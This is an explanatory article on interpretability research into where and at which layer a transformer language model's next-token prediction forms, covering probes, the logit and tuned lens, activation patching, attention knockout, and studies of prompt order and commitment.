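# Where in a prompt a language model's prediction forms, and why it may form only at the final token

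## What does it mean for a model to commit to a prediction at a token?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write a reply by running a language model repeatedly, adding one token to the text each time. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which compute a separate internal state for every token of the input. The model predicts the first token of the reply from the state at the last token of the prompt. That state depends on the states at earlier tokens. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, can read and alter any of these states.

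When a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", the answer might have formed at the word "Tower", in the middle of the sentence, or only at the end. Researchers often ask when the model "commits" to its answer, meaning the measurable point after which its top-ranked answer no longer changes. The term does not imply that the model deliberates.

### The grid of positions and layers

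*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that displays a model's computation as a grid. Each row is one token's position in the sequence, each column is a layer of the network, and each cell stands for a vector, a long list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt fills 480 cells, each standing for a vector of 1,600 numbers.

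Along a row, every layer adds something to the vector and passes on the sum. This running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the state at position *i* after layer ℓ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *m* comes from a feedforward block, which works on one position at a time, and *a* comes from attention, the only component that carries information between positions. Attention takes a weighted sum over the states at several positions, with weights that the model computes afresh for each input, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the current position. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out, the sum covers only positions up to and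 including *i*. This restriction is the causal mask: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

After the last layer, the output matrix (often called the "unembedding matrix") converts the vector into a score for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, so the model computes a next-token prediction at each token of the prompt, not just the last. Newcomers find this odd. It confused the thirteen philosophy graduate students at a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues so much that an unplanned discussion of it took up much of the session.

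### One prompt, position by position

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model has little context at "The", and thousands of continuations are possible. At "Eiffel", the obvious next token is "Tower". At "Tower" it might be "is", "was" or a comma; at "is", perhaps "a" or "located"; at "city", very probably "of". "Paris" is the right next token only at "of", so only the last position has to predict it. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes a model's outputs as shifted by one place relative to its inputs, so the token at position *i* has to turn into the token at position *i* + 1 over the course of the layers. When the model is answering a prompt, the predictions at earlier positions go unused because the prompt already contains the tokens that follow.

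Yet information related to Paris does appear earlier. Lincroft and colleagues translated the state of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, into vocabulary items at "Tower" after layer 20. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, although neither is a likely next word after "The Eiffel Tower". Whether the answer is already "there" at that point depends on what we mean by "there".

### Deep in the layers, or far along the tokens

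On such a grid, "when" a model commits to a prediction can mean two things. One is the layer, along the row for a single position, from which the leading candidate stays the same until the output. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats a phrase ending in "plasma". At the position where GPT-2 had to predict the repeated word, it did so correctly, but "plasma" became the leading candidate only in the very last layers.

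The other reading runs down the grid, from token to token: after how much of the text does the preferred answer stop changing? Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give this an exact form for yes-or-no questions on which the model writes some working before its verdict. At each token *t* they compute the log-probability that the model assigns to a "yes" answer and subtract the log-probability of a "no" answer:

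$$\delta_t = S_t(\text{yes}) - S_t(\text{no})$$

A positive δ favours yes. The commitment time is the first token before the verdict becomes visible at which the favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives, the margin |δ| reaches a set threshold, and the favoured answer does not flip at any later token before the verdict. The usual threshold is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88% for the favoured answer.

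Suppose δ is 0.4, 2.6, −0.3, 1.1, 2.3 and 3.0 at six successive tokens, and the model then writes "yes". The margin is large enough at the second token, but the preference flips at the third. The preference is stable from the fourth token on, and the margin is large enough again at the fifth, so the model commits at the fifth token.

The measure is retrospective, because nobody can know at the second token whether the model's preference will flip later. It also doesn't measure correctness. Zhang and colleagues found runs in which the model had stably preferred the wrong answer well before giving it. They warn against testing for commitment by letting the model continue from an intermediate point and checking its answer. If the model always picks its most probable token, it will reproduce its original text from any starting point, and the constant answer will look like early commitment.

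*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to written-out calculations. Its experiments stop the working at successive boundaries and prompt the model for a direct answer at each one. The commitment boundary is the first at which the answer is correct and stays correct at every later boundary, so a lucky early guess does not count. Unlike the rule of Zhang and colleagues, this one requires a correct answer, so a model that settles on a wrong one never commits, even though it would under the general sense of commitment, which requires only a stable prediction.

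Late commitment, which combines the two readings, occurs only at the final prompt token, usually in the middle or late layers. That token is a natural place for it because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, no other position has access to the entire input.

### Three senses of "the answer is there"

When someone says that a state already holds the answer, they may mean that the answer is *decodable*, so a trained readout can recover it from the activation (the vector in one cell of the grid), whether or not the model uses it. They may mean that it is the *current answer*, the one the model would give if it had to answer now. Or they may mean that the state is *causally used*, so changing it at that position and layer changes the output.

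An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a model reads the prompt "The label on the box reads R. R means blue and B means red. The box is". The correct next word is "blue". An experimenter has a thousand such prompts, half with the label R and half with the label B, all with the same key in the second sentence. Four positions in the R version might behave as follows.

| Position | Can a trained readout recover "blue"? | What would the model answer here? | Does swapping in the state from a B prompt change the output? |
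|---|---|---|---|
| The label "R" | Yes | Red | Yes |
| The full stop after it | Yes | Red | No |
| "red", at the end of the key | Yes | Blue | No |
| "is", the final prompt token | Yes | Blue | Yes |

At the label, the model has not yet processed the key and can at best guess that R stands for red. The readout still predicts blue correctly because its training examples always paired R with blue, so it learned the key from them and not from the model's state. If the experimenter varied the key from prompt to prompt, the readout's accuracy at this position would drop to chance. The state at the label does affect the answer, because the final position later retrieves the letter from it, but the letter is only one ingredient of the answer.

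The state at the full stop contains some information about the letter, but no later position uses it. By the end of the key, the text contains everything needed to answer, and if the prompt stopped there and asked for the colour, the model would output "blue". In the actual run, though, the final position gets the letter and the key directly from their own positions, and the state at "red" has no effect on the prediction. All three tests agree only at the final position.

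Asking the model for an answer partway through the text also has a drawback, because the question adds tokens at which the model can do the remaining computation. A correct answer therefore shows that the text so far was sufficient, but not that the model's state at the last word before the question already contained the result. Zhang and colleagues avoid free-form questions by scoring fixed answer phrases, but their result depends on the phrases they chose.

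### Four methods and what each one tests

A **linear probe** tests decodability. An experimenter trains this linear classifier on activations from many prompts, using the property of interest as the label, and then tests it on new prompts. High accuracy can come from the probe's own learning, as with the letter and the colour. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task with random labels, which detects probes that only memorise the identity of each word.

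Even a sound probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads true or false from the final prompt token of Google's Gemma-2-9B when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activation into thousands of simpler components. Only 2 of the 16 components that most closely matched the probe's direction were also among the 16 to which the model's output was most sensitive. Removing components that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's true-or-false output in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of components that ranked high only on similarity to the probe flipped the output in about 6% of cases, and removing the same number at random flipped it in 1%.

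The opposite mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, probes could recover little about the total from the states at the objects' own positions, yet replacing one of these states with one from another image could change the model's count. In the final layers, probes recovered the total from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the states had no effect. The study used an image model rather than a language model, and Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary, but the result shows that neither test can substitute for the other.

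The **logit lens** comes closest to the second sense, the answer the model would give now. It applies the output matrix directly to a state from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring words. In an example from Northeastern's university course notes, *Week 1*, the top word after "Miles Davis plays the" changes from "thing" to "jazz", "horn" and finally "trumpet", going from earlier to later layers. At the final prompt token, this list approximates the model's current answer. If "Paris" appears on the list at an earlier position, where the next token is something else, that means only that the word can be decoded from the state there.

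A list without the answer on it is weak evidence of absence. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the plain lens with a version that first applies a trained correction to the state. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the corrected lens ranked the eventual token first about 20% of the time from the first layer on, while the plain lens found almost nothing until the last stretch of layers. (A newer relative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for words that a state tends to make the model say now or later.)

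**Activation patching** tests whether an activation affects a model's output. The experimenter saves an activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it at a chosen position and layer during a run on a second prompt. If the second output moves toward the first, the activation carried something the output depends on. When Lincroft and colleagues inserted the layer-20 state from "Tower" at the last token of "Colosseum" in the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the completion changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

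The transplanted state may have encoded only which landmark the sentence was about, with the city computed at later positions, so this result does not show that the model had already settled on "Paris" at "Tower". The high rank of "France" suggests this explanation, and in a sentence ending "in the country of" the same transplant would presumably have produced "France". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the general point that a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts.

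Activation patching can run in two directions. Putting an activation from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting an activation from a damaged run into an intact one tests whether the original was necessary. One toy example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by combining information from both words. Restoring either word alone doesn't restore the completion, so testing each for sufficiency misses both, but damaging either one breaks the completion. Patching one site at a time can miss such combinations. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, in one idealised class of interactions, it misses 30% of the possible forms when two sites are involved and 71.4% when there are five.

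Patching the state at each layer and token position in turn can show which states an answer depends on. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports such a test on the largest version of GPT-2 with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The model gave "Paris" a probability of about 0.93, which fell to about 0.1 when the experimenter added noise to the word "Eiffel". Restoring single states from the run without noise raised the probability of "Paris" mainly at the last token of "Eiffel" in layers 10 to 20 and at the final token of the prompt from about layer 30 onward.

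**Attention knockout**, which Geva and colleagues introduced, also tests causal use, but of a route between positions rather than a state. It blocks one position from attending to another in a chosen band of layers by setting the relevant attention-mask entries to minus infinity, then measures how far the answer's probability falls. Since attention is the only channel between positions, a large fall means the output needed information that travelled by that route in those layers. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the same information may have moved to a third position earlier and been passed on from there.

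## At which layer does each token position settle on its next word?

Researchers call the point in the layers at which a position's top-ranked word stops changing a saturation event, and they usually look for it with the logit lens. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, writes $\hat v_t^{\ell}$ for the top word at position *t* after layer ℓ and defines the settling layer as

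$$\ell_t^{*} = \min\{\ell : \hat v_t^{\ell'} = \hat v_t^{L} \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

where *L* is the last layer. This is commitment measured in layers. The model's confidence in the word may still change afterwards.

### First, second and third choices

In one run of the largest GPT-2, "toy" became the top prediction at layer 44 of 48 and remained so through the final layer. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2025) examines what the remaining layers do. It extends the definition of the saturation layer to lower ranks, where the *k*-th saturation layer is the one after which the word in *k*-th place no longer changes. In the same run, "ball" settled into second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" into third at layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the top five places tended to settle in order of rank. This tendency was moderate on a strict measure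 that counts ties as disagreements, but stronger than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings.

Lioubashevski and colleagues found the same order in an image classifier and, for the top three choices, in a speech recogniser. They propose that the model determines each rank as a separate task, starting the next when one is done. To support this, they transplanted states between positions. In one text, GPT-2 predicted "artist" at both "wanted" and "the", but settled on it at layer 25 at one position and layer 40 at the other. Transplanting a state from the early-settling position usually made the other position settle at once if the state came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

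This is weaker evidence for a switch between tasks than it looks. The transplanted state already ranked "artist" first and had kept it there in its own run, so it might well do the same in another run. The top four choices also settled in order in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. A simpler explanation may be that the highest scores are further apart than the lower ones, so small updates keep reordering the lower ranks for longer.

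The order has some practical meaning. When GPT-2's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that choice had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% if it had settled only in the last layer.

### How much the depth varies

Lioubashevski and colleagues left out positions where the first choice settled in the last 15% of layers, because too few layers remained to study. That rule would exclude many positions in newer models. Hu had six open models continue nine prompts and found that the share of tokens settling in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six. The median token in gpt-oss-20B settled 87% of the way through the network. Llama's low figure is hard to interpret because the model had no training as an assistant and tended to repeat itself. One of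 its 2,048-token runs contained only 45 distinct tokens, and such repetitive text may be easier to predict.

In Hu's measurements, the probabilities at first spread over more candidate words as depth increases, then concentrate on fewer around the middle layers, well before the top word settles.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer model, "Lincoln" ranks first after "Abraham" from the first layer, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the second-to-last layer, and "second", in a passage about the speed of light, ranks first only in the last. A word can rank first at one layer without the position having settled on it. The correct next word ranked first at some layer for 47% of 204,800 tokens but at the output for only 39%, so at about one position in twelve it ranked first and was later overtaken.

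Token positions settle at different times even in a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), the output for the median token stopped changing by about the sixth pass, while the output for roughly one token in ten was still changing at the eighth.

Wrong answers tend to settle at later layers than right ones, but the relationship is weak. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) correlated the settling layer with incorrectness across several models and datasets. Of the correlations, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3, too weak to predict reliably from the settling layer whether a particular answer is right.

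### Common words early, content words late

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, studied which tokens rank first before a position settles on its next word. They gave four open models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and read each layer's prediction with the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens in the vocabulary ranked first in more than 75% of cases after the first layer, but in only about a third of cases at the output.

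After one layer, a position has gathered little context, so a common word is a sensible guess. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of all text. Later layers replace more than 80% of these common-word guesses according to the paper's introduction, and roughly 60% to 80% according to its detailed analysis. When the first layer's guess is a rarer word, later layers replace it almost every time.

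Function words tend to become the top prediction at early layers. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked highest around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked highest closer to layer 20. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a model whose early layers predict "the" nearly everywhere will match the final prediction whenever that prediction is "the". But Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering when they counted only the layer after which the word stayed the top prediction.

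The same word can also settle at different depths depending on what precedes it. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New" is in the text, "York" is much easier to predict. These figures cover only answers the model got right.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, saw a similar pattern in models that write out long reasoning. They recorded the first layer whose probabilities came within a set distance of the final ones. In an answer by gpt-oss-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often reached this point in fairly shallow layers. Results after a plus or equals sign, and the answer "13", reached it only in deeper layers. After the model had written "13" once, later occurrences reached it at earlier layers.

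Chen and colleagues also found that responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.69 across eight model variants and four benchmarks. But each correlation was computed from only five groups of responses, and one was as low as −0.66. These correlations describe whole responses, so they do not conflict with the finding that individual wrong answers settle slightly later.

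### Multiple-choice questions in two steps

Gupta and colleagues found that, at the end of a multiple-choice question, the valid options (the letters A to D, or "positive" and "negative") rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the model chose among them later. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the leading letter kept changing in the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment questions, "positive" led by default, on average, until the last layer.

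They checked this with activation patching, which does not depend on any lens. They took the state at the position that predicts the answer to a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer in an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, so later layers could still fetch the right set of options from the prompt. When they patched a layer beyond the transition, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

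An option may therefore rank highly halfway through the network only because it is a permitted answer. In Llama-3-8B, the tuned lens did not locate the transition correctly, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top words.

### Three phases, and what the lens can read

The lens comparison by Lombardo and colleagues suggested that the first layers contain more information about the eventual word than the early guesses might suggest. To trace how this information develops with depth, the researchers studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They identified the directions in the state on which each layer's trained correction acted most strongly, then compared those directions between neighbouring layers. The similarity rises, levels off and falls with depth, and they use the two bends in this curve to divide the network into three phases.

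The first phase covers about 20% of the layers. Each layer adds new directions to the state, and several candidate words build up at once. During this phase, the trained lens goes from ranking the eventual word first at 20% of positions to doing so at 35%. In the second phase, about 59% of the layers, one candidate gradually becomes stronger than the others, and the trained lens's figure reaches about 56%. In both phases, the plain lens finds the word at no more than about 10% of positions. In the last 21% of the layers, the updates become up to ten times larger and turn the state towards a form that the output matrix can decode. The plain lens improves only in this last phase, to between 30% and 50%.

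In deeper models, most of the additional layers belong to the middle phase, while the other two phases stay nearly constant in length. Lombardo and colleagues based the phases' names and functions on correlations and did not intervene on the models.

Some of the tokens that settled late when Hu measured them with the plain lens may have had a stable top prediction at an earlier layer, in a form that the lens could not decode. If so, the measured settling layer partly reflects when the lens can decode the prediction.

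### "Late crystallization" of facts

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) makes the strongest claim of late settling, arguing that facts "crystallize" abruptly at the final layers rather than building up gradually. Gao reports that 85.9% of correct answers never appear among the top ten words at any intermediate layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

Gao uses the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer's first token after every layer. The emergence point is the first layer at which this token is in the top ten. If the token isn't in the top ten at any intermediate layer, Gao records the final layer, layer 28, as the emergence point. This happened for 702 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

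The criterion also counts an answer as late if the model never ranks it highly, even at the final layer. The effect is clearest when Gao tightens the threshold from the top ten words to the top one. Then 100% of the answers count as late, although the model prefers the correct option to the false ones on only about 22% of the questions. On many questions, the model may never form a correct prediction. Using the answer's first token adds to the problem, because TruthfulQA's reference answers are mostly full sentences and may begin with a word like "The" that carries none of the fact.

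Gao repeats the measurement with a tuned lens to check whether the result is due to the logit lens. The share of late answers is almost the same, at 85.7%, but the two lenses give the same emergence layer for only 74.9% of the questions. Every question that is late under both lenses counts as a match, so at least 11% of the questions must be late under the logit lens alone, and about as many under the tuned lens alone. For at least a fifth of the questions, then, the lenses disagree about whether the answer is late.

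The average emergence layers, 27.3 and 25.1, support the same conclusion. They imply that the answers that surface early first appear around layer 23 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens. So the lens makes a large difference to when individual answers appear, but apparently not to the total, which probably depends more on including answers that the model would not have given.

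Results limited to correct answers support this reading. In Pythia-6.9B, Gao classes 93.4% of answers as late. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to facts that the same model recalled correctly and found that single-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 of 32. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that answers the model recalls correctly can form before the last layer.

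| Model | Correct answers outside the top ten at every intermediate layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% |

The share also varies widely between models. Gao links the differences to the models' attention designs, but did not test this by changing any one model's design. In a pilot with the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained as an assistant, the share fell to 37.3%.

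Gao's evidence that the effect is specific to facts comes from a sentiment task, on which only 0.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers emerged late. That task has just two valid labels, and the multiple-choice experiments showed that valid labels can enter the top ranks long before the model selects one. A top-ten criterion would therefore show early emergence even if the selection came late.

### Settling on a token or on an answer

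All of these measures track single tokens, but an answer can be worded in several ways. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer is St. Basil's Cathedral, and the reply could begin with "Saint" (probability 0.244), "St" (0.115) or "C", for "Cathedral" (0.131). Together these tokens had about half of the total probability, but the model produced "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which was the most probable single token at 0.312.

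To measure this, Yeom and colleagues add up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted wording of the answer:

$$P_{\text{mass}}(t; c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

Here *c* is the answer as a concept, $S_c$ is the set of first tokens of its wordings, *Q* is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Nine models trained as assistants, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, each answered 3,000 short questions, always choosing the most probable token. A wrong reply counts as a "commitment failure" if the correct concept had a total probability of at least 0.2 when the answer began. Commitment failures made up 16% of wrong replies in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B.

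These percentages, which reach 47%, may overstate how often the models had the correct answer available when they made an error. In about 80% of the failures, the reply began with a valid first token but continued incorrectly, such as "Adam Levine" when the answer was "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model already favored Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish this from a case where the model initially favored Adam Smith.

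The remaining 20% or so are cases like St. Basil's, where the first token was wrong. They make up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong replies, depending on the model. To explain these failures, Yeom and colleagues compare them with correct replies that also had a probability of at least 0.2 on the right concept. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable correct token averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct replies. They conclude that the two groups had similar support for the answer but differed in how widely that support was spread across tokens.

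The correct concept had less probability in the failures than in the correct replies. The wrong token averaged 0.44 in the failures, which leaves at most 0.56 for the correct concept, compared with an average of at least 0.78 in the correct replies. Some answers are still wrong because the correct concept's probability is spread over several wordings, mainly in small models and in models without assistant training. When the largest assistant models fail, nearly all of the correct concept's probability is on one token, but a single wrong token has more. The average probability of that wrong token rises with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models.

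In 500 full-sentence replies from Qwen3.5-9B, the correct concept's total probability was close to zero except at the token where the answer began, because the next word at other positions was some other part of the sentence. At the token where the answer began, it averaged 0.92 in correct replies and 0.77 in wrong ones.

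## Why would the answer be missing from earlier positions?

A state in the middle of a prompt often cannot hold the final answer, because the text up to that point does not determine it. Even where the text does determine the answer, the model may not compute it there, because training rewards computing it early only under certain conditions.

### What the text so far allows

Because of the causal mask, two prompts that share their first 50 tokens produce identical states at those 50 positions in every layer, whatever comes next. A probe that reads only these states must give the same output for both prompts. If the prompts have different answers, the probe gets at least one of them wrong.

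Consider an invented prompt about seven boxes: "Box A holds a key, box B a coin, box C a map, box D a ring, box E a pen, box F a bell and box G a shell. Box D holds a". The answer is "ring". Suppose an experimenter writes thousands of such prompts, shuffling the objects each time and picking the box in the last sentence at random. At the end of the first sentence, seven questions are equally likely, and each has a different answer. Write *u* for the text so far, *h*(*u*) for a state computed from it, *Y* for the answer and *g* for any probe, however powerful. Then

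$$P\big(g(h(u)) = Y\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_y P(Y = y \mid u)\Big] = \frac{1}{7}$$

The middle term is the success rate of the best possible guess from the text alone. Until the last sentence names a box, that rate is about 14%, so no probe can exceed it, even if the model is larger or the probe is better trained.

The ceiling applies to the answer, not to the facts behind it. The state at the end of the first sentence could hold the contents of all seven boxes, and seven separate probes, one per box, could each be right every time. (Entity-tracking experiments use probes of this kind.)

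The shared-prefix argument rules out only the positions before "D", where the prompt has not yet named the box. If each word is one token, "ring" could form at "D", "holds" or the final "a", and the argument does not explain why it would form only at "a".

The ceiling also depends on the data. If half of the prompts asked about box A, guessing the contents of box A would be right half of the time. If three of the seven boxes held a coin and the queries were random, guessing "coin" would be right three times out of seven. A probe that scores 40% in the middle of a prompt may therefore be doing no better than the best guess.

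### When the passage comes last

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, applied the same argument to reading tests in which a model chooses one of four options on the basis of a passage. If the passage comes first, the states at the options can draw on it. If the question and options come first and the passage last, they cannot. Ok and Lee write this as

$$I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

where *C* is the passage, *Q* the question, *O* the options and $h_O$ the states at the options. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Given the question and options, the states at the options reveal nothing about the passage.

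Models were much less accurate when the passage came last, even though the final token can still draw on the whole prompt. Ok and Lee note that a good enough final step could do all of the comparing by itself. Across four datasets and 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, a loss of 14.72 points. The loss was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, lost 11.8 points.

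Ok and Lee considered two other explanations. The first was that models forget the options while processing the passage, but models repeated the options slightly more accurately with the passage last (94.7%) than with the passage first (93.5%). The second was that models are less familiar with the passage-last format, but models with and without assistant training had nearly the same accuracy gap between the two formats, and five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because both kinds of model may have seen far more passage-first text in their original training.

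Comparisons with other architectures support the view that the causal mask contributes to the loss. In Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, every position in the prompt can draw on every other, and the loss averaged only 2.3 points. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can also attend in both directions, lost 1.5 points in one version and gained 0.4 in another. Older bidirectional encoders such as BERT also showed almost no loss, but they scored 21% to 24% on questions where guessing would give 25%, so they had no above-chance accuracy to lose. FalconMamba-7B uses no attention but processes text strictly from left to right, and it lost about 18 points. This suggests that the loss comes from the direction of processing rather than from attention itself.

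These models also differ in their training, so intervening on a single model is a more direct test. The table gives average accuracy over the 21 models.

| Order of the prompt | Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first | None | 69.3% |
| Passage first | Options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5% |
| Passage last | None | 54.5% |
| Passage last | States at the options replaced with those from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
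| Passage last | Options repeated after the passage | 62.8% |

Blocking attention lowered scores by 26.8 points, far more than moving the passage to the end did. The Qwen models account for the excess, losing about 40 points on average. Several of them scored only 25% to 30% on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with around 90% when the passage came last. In these models, blocking must have disrupted more than the options' access to the passage. The Llama and Gemma models lost about 12 points on average, close to the 13 or 14 points they lost when the passage came last. In these two families, the options' lack of access to the passage could explain most of the loss from putting the passage last.

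Activation patching helped some model families but not others. When Ok and Lee replaced the states at the options in the later half of the layers, the Qwen models gained about 9 points on average and the Gemma models about 7, while the Llama models lost about 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on middle-school reading questions rose from 62.8% to 88.7%, close to the 90.6% it scored when the passage came first. The states at the options in that model evidently carry much of the information about which option fits the passage, so a large part of the answer can form before the final token when the text allows it. The Llama results don't support this, and it is unclear why the families differ.

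Written reasoning should also help, because it comes after both the options and the passage. It cut the average gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points across the 21 models. But Ok and Lee scored these answers differently, and accuracy was lower with reasoning in both orders. The gap shrank because passage-first accuracy fell further. The evidence from Gemini is clearer, because its passage-last accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.9% with reasoning, and the gap shrank to 2 points.

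The causal mask does not explain why the loss was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A but only 9.9 points when it was option D, since the states at all four options are equally cut off from the passage. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but distance would affect how well later positions retrieve an option, not what the option's state contains.

A passage placed last can still help. The 21 models scored about the same with the passage last as with no passage, which Ok and Lee take as a sign that the models ignored it. But Gemini scored 75.5% with the passage last and 66.4% without it. Gemini answered 92.7% of the SciQ questions correctly without the passage, so on most of those questions the shared-prefix limit would not have stopped the answer from forming at the options, before the passage began.

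### Putting the question first can hurt

In experiments on text, language models answered questions less accurately, on average, when the question came before the passage than when it came after. Early access to the question is therefore not enough, even though it lets each token of the passage draw on the question and could let the model pick out the relevant sentence as it goes along. *It Is Not About What You Say* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, on three datasets. Accuracy averaged 36.4% with the question first and 49.9% with the passage first. Only two combinations of model and dataset did better with the question first, each by about a point. Ok and Lee found a similar difference, 11.7 points on a measure of word overlap, when ten newer models wrote free-form answers to questions about Wikipedia passages.

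Models that take images show the same effect. They convert the image into a series of tokens, one for each patch, and process these in the same sequence as the text. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compared placing the question before and after the image in five open models. On NaturalBench, the study counted a group of related questions as correct only if the model answered all of them correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the image first. Three other models also did worse with the question first, and one of them, LLaVA-1.5, answered "Yes" to everything. The order made no significant difference for Gemma-3-27B. It was the largest of the five and the only one in which image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, so the study cannot separate these two possible reasons.

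The models did make some use of the early question. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, the logit lens decoded "adult" and "chase" at patches where it otherwise decoded more generic words. Across images, the states at the patches also moved further from those the model computed for the image alone. Accuracy still fell, even though the question had changed the patch states in a relevant way.

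Abhinandan and colleagues attribute this to the final token attending only weakly to a question hundreds of image tokens back. In 150 cases, peak attention to the question was 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with the image first. The model settled early on a wrong answer in 41% of these cases with the question first, compared with 2% with the image first. These figures exaggerate the contrast because the researchers chose cases that the model got wrong with the question first and right with the image first.

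Their knockout experiment avoids this problem because it used 250 yes-or-no cases chosen without regard to the outcome. They blocked the final token from attending to the question or the image in every layer.

| Order | Accuracy before blocking | Change when the final token cannot attend to the question | Change when it cannot attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 57.6% | +0.4 points | −9.6 points |
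| Image first | 58.8% | −5.6 points | 0 points |

In both orders, the final token relied directly on whichever part came last. It may not need to use the earlier part directly, because the later part's tokens already contain information from it. When the image comes first, the question tokens can gather what matters from the image, and the final token can get the result from them. When the question comes first, the image tokens would have to do this instead, and they seem to do it less well. Abhinandan and colleagues acknowledge that an early question can still reach the final token indirectly, so their experiment does not show that the model ignores it.

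Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), working independently, found in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* that three models lost 6 to 26 points of accuracy when the question came before the image. Inserting states from the image-first run into the question-first run had almost no effect in early layers but sharply restored accuracy in a narrow band of middle layers. They also closed most of the gap with a few steps of extra training on each test question. That training pushed each model toward its own image-first answer to the same question, so the improvement does not show that the models had learned to use an early question.

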